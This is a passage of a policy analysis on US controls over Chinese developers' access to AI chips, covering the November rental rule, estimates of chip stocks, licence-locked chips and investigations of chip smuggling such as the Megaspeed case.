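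BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. That seems a good answer when a seller ships new chips to a data centre, and the licences for the five named countries are ordinary export controls. The answer is weaker when an operator rents out chips it already owns, because only data moves. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition existing operators would break by continuing to operate without a licence.

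BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal under the October 2023 rule, which it reads as requiring a licence whenever a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The older test can catch rentals that the new threshold misses, such as a Chinese developer's use of 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, and can miss rentals that the new threshold catches, such as the use of 2,000 out of 10,000. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing.

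Even if the courts eventually sided with the operators, many would probably comply in the meantime. A data centre operator in Malaysia needs a licence for its next order of Nvidia chips, and it would be suing the agency that issues the licence.

### What companies did in the first weeks

The Information reported on 19 November, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to rent B300 chips in Indonesia. The cluster was due to start work as early as 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays that Moonshot had agreed to pay about 50% up front, or $75 million, when the typical 15% would have been about $22 million. This suggests that Moonshot was desperate for chips.

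The report doesn't give the size of the cluster. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 1,400 B300s for three years, which is roughly six times the threshold. The deal would therefore almost certainly have needed a licence, and Moonshot apparently didn't think it worth waiting for one. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). If the report is right, Moonshot lost computing it was counting on for next year but none it was already using.

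Other companies pulled back too. Hindustan Times reports that bankers began reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to rent to ByteDance. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It is unclear whether this halt is temporary.

These operators and suppliers face the kind of threat that compute denial requires. An operator risks losing future chips if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold without a licence, but can expect to keep buying them if it stops, subject to any local licence requirement. It also knows exactly what it has to do. Early signs suggest that such a threat can work quickly on companies whose whole business depends on Nvidia. An AI developer would be harder to influence, because it has other reasons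 to publish its weights and other places to look for chips.

Moonshot has already stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe, according to a source quoted in the Reuters report in The Business Times. Section 744.24 applies there too, so a large cluster would also need a licence. The same source said that Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that some Chinese companies are exploring access to American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. The insiders described this as risky and said that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

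### The forecasts for Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, and that capacity available in China couldn't make up the difference. On the usual schedule, K4 would arrive around January 2027, but this person thought it could slip to the middle of that year.

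We can roughly estimate the replacement share, r, from the forecast by assuming that Moonshot gets 80% of its compute overseas and releases models at a pace proportional to its compute. Both assumptions are invented. If the interval between releases doubles after Moonshot loses its overseas compute, it must be working with half of its former total. It already had 20% in China, so it must have found another 30% of the former total to replace what it lost, which makes r 30/80, or about 0.38. If only 60% of its compute was overseas, r is 10/60, or about 0.17.

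In the earlier example, with V at 200 and B at 100, a penalty that is sure to be imposed deters release when r is below 0.5. Both results are below that, and an interval longer than 12 months would make r lower still. But Moonshot could protect its release schedule by serving fewer customers, and the shorter delay would then reflect only part of its loss. A model's development time also depends on things that more chips can't speed up, so the calculation is only a rough estimate of r.

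Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. One person told Reuters that Zhipu had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These forecasts come from very few people. One person supplied both Moonshot estimates, and one supplied the new date for GLM-5.5. VOA repeats what Reuters reported. Reuters' sources may know the companies' plans well, but they could also have reasons to exaggerate the damage, such as persuading Beijing to let in more H200s. I still give some weight to insiders who predict serious delays, because a company that needs customers and investors usually wants to look unaffected, as Zhipu did after its listing.

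The forecast for Moonshot also depends on the company losing all overseas access, which may not happen. BIS reviews licence applications case by case and could grant them, or it could fail to enforce the rule. ChinaTalk thinks enforcement is uncertain because, about a week after BIS issued the rule, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. But Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told Hindustan Times that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

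The release dates will take time to interpret. Existing operators can keep serving Moonshot until 17 February, so the company could finish most of K4's training on the chips it rents now. A January release of K4 would not prove that Moonshot could manage without overseas chips. The model after K4 would be a better test.

### Blocked distillation as a second cause

American developers were also making distillation harder during these months. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation campaigns. It attributed the campaigns to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI have described efforts to block such campaigns. These safeguards reportedly helped delay GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources said they had slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling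 models from Google and Meta, although it denies that K3 owed its performance to distillation.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two pressures affect different stages of development. Losing distilled data mainly hurts post-training, in which a developer refines a model it has already built, so it should delay the updates released between flagships. Losing overseas chips mainly hurts pretraining, the much larger run that produces a new flagship. If he is right, a delay to an update such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would point to the loss of distilled data, and a delay to a flagship such as K4 would point to the loss of overseas chips.

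GLM-5.5 doesn't fit this neatly, because it is a flagship and distillation safeguards reportedly caused part of its first delay. The two causes probably also make each other worse. A developer that can't collect another company's answers has to generate more training data with its own models, which uses chips it could otherwise have used for the next training run. Nobody outside these companies can yet say how much of a delay each one causes.

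### The rule applies whether or not a developer publishes

The new rule treats developers of closed and open-weight models alike. If Moonshot had kept K3 and every later model closed, its Indonesian deal would still have needed a licence. The delays are therefore some evidence of how much losing computing hurts a developer, but not of whether the threat of losing it would have stopped the developer from releasing its weights. Taking overseas rental away from every Chinese company also leaves Washington with fewer threats to make against any one of them.

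The licences could change that if BIS approved data centres that serve developers who submit their models for testing and withhold dangerous weights, and refused those that serve developers who don't. A developer like Moonshot would then have a lot to lose by publishing dangerous weights, and could keep its computing by withholding them. No report suggests that BIS plans to use the licences this way, and the rule lists no factors for its decisions, so developers have no reason to expect it. The arrangement would also be awkward because the seller or the data centre applies for the licence, so Moonshot would need a foreign operator willing to make its case.

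The Information reported in August, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware, that Kimi K3 was one of the main reasons Washington proposed the rule. The complaints were about distillation and the servers in Thailand, but a Chinese developer might still conclude that publishing a very strong model leads Washington to tighten the rules for everyone.

That would be a weak deterrent for any one company, because its competitors would suffer most of the losses. Suppose a release led to new controls that made Chinese developers lose 1,000 in total, including 80 for the company that released the weights. If that company gained 100 by publishing, it would still publish. Beijing would have more reason than the developer to prevent the release, because the Chinese industry as a whole would lose far more than it gained.

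## Estimates of the chips developers already hold

A Chinese developer that could no longer buy new American chips or rent them overseas would still have the chips in its own data centres, which the US government cannot take back. The effect of the penalty would therefore depend partly on how many chips the developer owns and how quickly they fall behind the frontier. Researchers have made several estimates of the number of chips in China as a whole, but the figures for individual developers are much less reliable.

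### Counting the chips in China

Most researchers measure chip holdings in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by this measure, which understates its value for serving models to users.

Legal sales are the easiest to count. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips of each type the company sold. For example, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At an assumed $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips, or about 225,000 H100-equivalents.

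Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that comes to roughly 1 million. The estimate counts nearly all H800 and H20 chips as Chinese-owned, because Nvidia designed them for China, and assumes that every Ascend chip Huawei makes also goes to Chinese customers. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

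Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which ChinaTalk published in spring 2026, tries to include them:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
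| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million in China. Zakaria takes his Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so his count and Epoch's are not independent where they overlap. The low and high ends of his range for the total match the sums of the four rows' low ends and high ends. The total would reach either extreme only if all four rows were wrong in the same direction, so if the rows' ranges are right, his range for the total is probably wider than the 90% confidence interval he says it is.

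The rental row is the least certain, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad. That seems mistaken, since the chips in a run mostly exchange data with each other and can all be in the same building in Malaysia.

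Corvino, in a companion article of the same title, instead estimated how many chips China's AI services and training runs need. He estimated that serving users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for likely under-reporting, and guessed how many runs other developers do. That came to 298 million chip-hours a year, enough to occupy about 128,000 chips for four months. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, which brought his estimate of the total to 2.8 million.

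The match with Zakaria's total is less reassuring than it looks. Corvino's last step divides the number of installed chips, which already allows for idle time, by a 20% rate that allows for idle time again. If he had instead divided the average number of chips in use, about 271,000, by 20%, he would have gotten about 1.4 million. The 20% is also largely a guess, and his own range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

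Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 study of customs records, which found that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is twice the share in the ownership figures, perhaps partly because customs records include some smuggled servers. ChinaTalk estimated in November that 1.2 million H100-equivalents were rented. If those make up a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million. China's stock has certainly grown since the spring, but some of the difference probably comes from the change of method.

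### What individual developers have

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chips is SemiAnalysis's early 2025 figure of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, reported in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*. The estimate included 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, which are much slower, the total was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, or about half the chip count.

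A leaked transcript from mid-2026 suggests a similar amount. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s (Digital Citizen, *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*). He also reportedly mentioned an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). It isn't clear whether the 20,000 includes them. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), and a founder raising money to buy computing power has a reason to stress how little he has.

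No public count of Moonshot's chips exists, but the size of its models gives a rough minimum. Cunningham estimates that the main training run for Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming 35 trillion tokens of text because Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number. He thinks this run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model. Doing five times the work of the main run in six months would take about 19,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Serving users would take more. This figure includes any chips Moonshot rents, and it rents heavily.

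Zhipu's accounts show that it spent 1.15 billion yuan (roughly $160 million) on computing services in the first half of 2025. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would rent 12,000 to 18,000 H100s for the whole six months. Zhipu rented these chips, so they would not be part of a stock it could use after a cutoff.

The big internet companies own far more chips but disclose little about how many. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that the company had enough H800s for "at least another couple of generations" of its main model, according to BNN Bloomberg. He said much the same in May 2025, as KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"* reports, and again that August, according to Li (2025), writing for TMTPost. Tencent had an incentive to reassure investors. It was also ordering new Nvidia chips between the first and second statements,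 according to Epoch AI, so we can't tell how long the original stock alone would have lasted.

Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to the Bank of Finland's research unit BOFIT (2026). That sum includes buildings and power supplies, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. Alibaba has its own chip company, T-Head, which Zakaria estimates had sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s. ByteDance publishes no count either. Its largest known source of computing is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which it rents from the American company Oracle and could lose under the November rule.

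Not all of a large company's chips are available for training models. Epoch AI points out that an AI laboratory may have no access to many of the chips its parent company owns. Tencent uses its chips first for advertising and content recommendations, which bring in money immediately, and only then for training.

American developers have far more chips. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least 50 times as many as Liang reportedly claimed for DeepSeek.

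### A developer frozen at today's stock

Suppose a developer is level with the frontier when a cutoff begins, and it keeps all its chips but gets no more. If training methods become a times more efficient each year for everyone, the developer can still train a model next year that would have needed a times as much compute this year. Its competitors get the same improvement and also increase their training compute g times a year, so they can train one that would have needed a × g times as much.

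With a = 3 and g = 5, the frozen developer's effective compute is 3 times as high after a year, while the frontier's is 15 times as high. The frontier passed the level of 3 after ln(3)/ln(15) = 0.41 years. The developer is therefore 0.59 years, or about seven months, behind. In general, it falls behind each year by

1 − ln(a)/ln(a × g) years

A value of g = 5 looks high for late 2026. It is close to the growth that researchers commonly quoted for the largest training runs up to 2024, but hardware has grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the same rate for the computing power of new chips sold since 2024. Developers can make training runs grow faster than the hardware for a while by running them longer or giving them a larger share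 of their chips, but not indefinitely.

Estimates of *a* vary more. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60, so *a* = 3 is at the bottom. The table shows how many months a frozen developer falls behind in each year.

| Growth in training compute | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| g = 5 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

A delay of four to six months a year seems a fair central guess. The delay builds up, so with g = 2.5 and a = 3 the developer would be about 16 months behind after three years. Reuters' source expected a delay of about the same size for Moonshot's next model, although in that case the company would lose chips it already uses.

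The formula assumes that new methods reach everyone at once, which favors the frozen developer. American companies keep many of their methods secret, and a developer needs chips for experiments to find new methods itself. But distillation would help the frozen developer keep up.

A developer can also move chips from other work into training. Doubling the compute in its main run would recover ln(2)/ln(15) years, or about three months, at the faster rates of g = 5 and a = 3. It could do this only once or twice before running out of chips to move.

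Growing customer demand would take chips away from training and research. Corvino estimates that the world's use of AI, measured in tokens, grows roughly fivefold a year, and better methods offset only part of that. Suppose a frozen developer begins with 40% of its chips serving users and the rest for training and research. If serving grows to take 80%, the share for training and research shrinks to a third of its former size, which delays the developer by another five months at the same rates. The developer could turn customers away, but it would lose income.

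If a tenth of the developer's chips failed every year, it would fall behind by only two more weeks a year. It could lose smuggled chips faster, because Nvidia doesn't repair them.

### What the delay means for deterrence

A developer that has finished training a model needs almost no computing to publish the weights. The chips it already holds would probably be enough to train the next model too. If DeepSeek really has the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, it could do a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 35 days, and all the experiments around it in about six months. So a cutoff does little to hinder the release of the model that the US government wants to keep private, or the training of one more of the same size. It puts the developer at a disadvantage later, when its competitors have moved on to larger models.

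This delay raises r, the share of the loss that a developer can make up. In the earlier example, a listing denied compute worth 50 in each future year, and the risk of going out of business brought the total down to 200. The first year accounts for 40 of that and the second for 32. Suppose a developer can replace a quarter of each year's loss with smuggled and Chinese chips, and its stock makes up the rest for the first year. Then

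r = (40 + 0.25 × 160) / 200 = 0.40

A listing that is certain to follow publication would still deter the developer, which would lose 120 and gain 100 by publishing. If the stock lasts two years, r rises to 0.52, the loss falls to 96, and the developer publishes. These numbers are invented, but they show that one extra year of stock can change whether the developer publishes.

Tencent is therefore probably harder to deter than Moonshot or Zhipu, which rent much of their computing. It is less clear how easily DeepSeek could be deterred. In the leaked transcript, published in translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang says DeepSeek could live on selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. A company that can survive on the chips it has is less afraid of losing new ones. But Liang wants to build artificial general intelligence, and Fan and Li report that DeepSeek was raising money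 partly to expand its computing. A freeze would ruin that plan even if the company survived. Liang also promised investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models, so the company has a public commitment to publishing.

A threat announced well in advance also gives developers time to stock up. Tencent built its stockpile in response to earlier US export controls, according to Caixin Global (2025). Licensed sales make the problem worse, because the chips that the United States sells to maintain its threat also help buyers withstand a cutoff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million H200-class chips. If all of them arrived, they would increase Zakaria's count of chips inside China by more than half.

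### Chips that stop working without a licence

One proposed way around this problem is to sell chips that need a new licence every few months. The maker would build a secure module with its own secret key into each chip. A regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for that chip to run for a set time or a set number of operations. The module would check the signature and track how much of the licence had been used. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner loaded another one. The owner could load it by hand, so the data centre wouldn't need a permanent connection to the regulator.

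If a developer published dangerous weights, the regulator could refuse to renew its chip licences. With 90-day licences, all of the developer's licensed chips would stop working within three months. Stockpiling chips, which today helps a developer withstand a cutoff, would no longer protect it, because it would stand to lose the chips it already held. Smuggled chips would also stop working unless someone kept getting licences for them.

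No company is known to sell AI chips that work like this. The technology closest to being used only checks a chip's location. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that verifies where its chips are, according to a Reuters report cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In March 2026, a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips. Location checks would help BIS find smuggled chips, but BIS still could not switch them off.

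The scheme wouldn't cover the chips that Chinese developers already own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that existing chips lack such sophisticated mechanisms and recommends that governments locate and track these chips instead. A chipmaker might be able to add a licence check to some of them through a software update, but a developer that feared a cutoff would refuse to install it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests withholding updates to chips' built-in software as a penalty. That would affect installed chips, but only mildly, because they would keep running the old version.

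The chips developers already hold would soon provide a small share of their computing power if they kept buying new ones. If a developer's computing power grew 2.5 times a year, entirely through licensed chips, its older, unlicensed chips would provide only 16% of the total after two years.

Security is a harder problem because the owner has the chip in its own building and can spend months attacking the module, perhaps with help from its government. One successful attack might unlock every chip of that design. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and a fault in the licensing system could stop the chips of customers who had done nothing wrong.

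Washington would also find it even harder to give a credible assurance than it does with the Entity List. If BIS refused a renewal over a trade dispute, the developer would lose the chips it had already paid for as well as future ones. Li reports that Beijing was already becoming more sceptical about the H20's security in August 2025. Beijing now restricts imports of the H200, and it would probably keep out chips that a foreign government could turn off, in which case Chinese developers would have none for Washington to disable.

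## Investigations of chip smuggling

A developer that can't buy chips legally can turn to smugglers. Researchers estimate that smugglers moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so a newly listed developer would find a large black market already in place. The researchers extrapolated much of that total from a few big cases that no court has decided.

### Estimates of the yearly total

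The best-known estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

CNAS estimated chip smuggling by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI later reused these inputs, 38 to 150 sellers each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. Sales per seller are by far the less certain input.

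| Estimate (90% range in brackets) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | None | None |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its estimate. None covers 2026.

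The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from reported cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from a prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 from the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the chips missing at Megaspeed did. The middle of each range, plus the smaller cases, comes to about 190,000. Epoch AI then deducts a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves 150,000. The total number of smuggled chips would be 600,000 if that is a quarter of everything smuggled, or 1.5 million if it is a tenth.

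A great deal depends on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The rate counts chips that journalists wrote about as well as those in indictments, often long after delivery. It therefore doesn't measure a smuggler's chance of arrest, and a buyer's chance of losing any particular shipment is probably lower.

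Smuggling cases proven in court give a minimum for the total. Counting all allegations gives a less certain minimum, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI is still almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, because so much smuggling goes undetected.

Trade records provide partial evidence of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 each. But customs figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

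Searches for individual transactions find much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

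Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the chip diversion found so far was a drop in the ocean, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would fit the C4ADS cases, but not the $2.5 billion that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

### Prosecutions

The table shows the main US criminal cases in Epoch AI's tally, which dates from April 2026.

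| Case | Chips | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000, half of them B200s | $2.5 billion | Charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Not given | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Not given | Alleged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Not given | Alleged |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in the Supermicro case from their value. Prosecutors say a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They claim that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. The Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

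The Hao Global plea deal is the strongest evidence in the table, but it covers less than 1% of the tally. Most of the other allegations have not been tested in court.

In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill meant to improve detection of chip smuggling. It would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in successful cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The office of the bill's sponsor said that at least eight Chinese networks had made deals worth more than $100 million each. The Straits Times reports that officials had already identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities, but did not put them on the Entity List.

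### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented many of them to Alibaba. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that the company emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created a unit in Singapore. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully before November 2026, but Megaspeed is suspected of also sending chips into China.

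The main public evidence is that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These figures are from Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't inspected.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In 2025, American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it. Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang left that August.

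On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, five companies connected to it, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. It cited a significant risk that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips or could become involved in diverting them, but described no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* also says it is unclear what findings led BIS to list Apex.

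Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired a US law firm to verify its compliance. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed when BIS listed it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

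Jensen Huang, by then reinstated, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said Nvidia was still investigating but had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Such proof would embarrass Nvidia, so its failure to find any doesn't clear Megaspeed.

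### Apex's payments and the delay in Washington

The widely repeated figure of $4.2 billion in advance payments comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. According to the Reuters account in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, Apex paid about that much "to Megaspeed and other companies" to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and in return received a pledge over some of the companies' assets. Megaspeed's share of the payments is therefore unknown.

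Corporate filings provide evidence of the pledge but not of its amount. They show that Apex has a claim of undisclosed size on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024.

Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed documents covering 110 transactions worth $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026). That total includes advance payments, loans and supplementary agreements, so it may count some money more than once. Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead or who used the hardware, and the documents do not confirm that any of it reached China. The large advance payments show that Alibaba badly wanted computing power abroad, but an ordinary rental customer might make them too, and Reuters' source said such arrangements are common.

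The Treasury's complaint that Commerce had ignored a months-old consensus is only part of the dispute over why the listing took so long. Infobae relays a New York Times report that Commerce's investigation passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case. The transfer could have an innocent explanation, since the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't testify on 17 December, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

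### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

In February 2026 a senior US official went beyond the 2025 allegation about shell companies and told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond and Nvidia declined to comment. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances.

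In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported technical evidence from the weights of published models. Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers that the chips generate, and the arrangement of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores each chip has. Traces of that arrangement remain in the finished weights. The paper found Blackwell patterns in both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, in Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and in one model each from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Ant Group.

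The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The weakest match among the six Blackwell models was 49 standard deviations, while chance alone would be expected to produce a best match of about 8. The study is self-published, but anyone with the weights can try to repeat it. It identifies the kind of chip used to set up each model, which seems very likely to be the kind used to train it.

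The study can't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, so the only public evidence for smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia is still an unnamed official's claim. The same uncertainty applies to Moonshot. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government says the company both bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud computing. Kratsios had said Moonshot's servers were in Thailand.

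This kind of analysis gives a developer that uses banned chips a new reason to keep its weights private, because investigators can use published weights as evidence. In the deterrence model, this raises p1 relative to p0, but probably only a little, since officials had accused DeepSeek two months before it published V4.

### Could a listed developer rely on smuggled chips?

Smuggling seems to supply enough chips for one developer. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's final training run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Based on the average price in the Supermicro case, the servers that prosecutors say reached China through that scheme in April and May 2025 would have held about 16,000 chips.

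Few sellers work on that scale. One told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A developer that bought a large cluster in small lots would have to combine chips from many deliveries, possibly of different models, and arrange its own repairs. A large supplier avoids some of these problems but is more likely to attract investigators. After BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company, a buyer that had planned the following year's cluster around that supply would have had to find another source.

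Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), based on a Financial Times investigation, described B200s as widely available in China in mid-2025, after smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In the two deals for which it gives both prices, the price of 4,800 chips rose from $180 million to $230 million (28%), and the price of about 2,000 chips rose from $50 million to $103 million (106%). At these mark-ups, a developer would get 49% to 78% as many chips as it could have bought legally with the same money. A well-funded company could afford that for one cluster, but paying it year after year would be a serious handicap.

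Listing a Chinese company adds little to its risk in buying Blackwell chips, because US law already prohibits selling them to any Chinese company without a licence. Chinese law allows their sale within China, and American prosecutors can't easily reach a buyer in Beijing. Middlemen face most of the risk of arrest, whether or not the final customer is listed.

The newest Zhipu model that Unemployment Labs could read still showed the pattern of Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, as did the newest models from Alibaba and Tencent. Since Zhipu is listed and the other two are not, its result is only weak evidence that listed developers have more trouble getting Blackwells.

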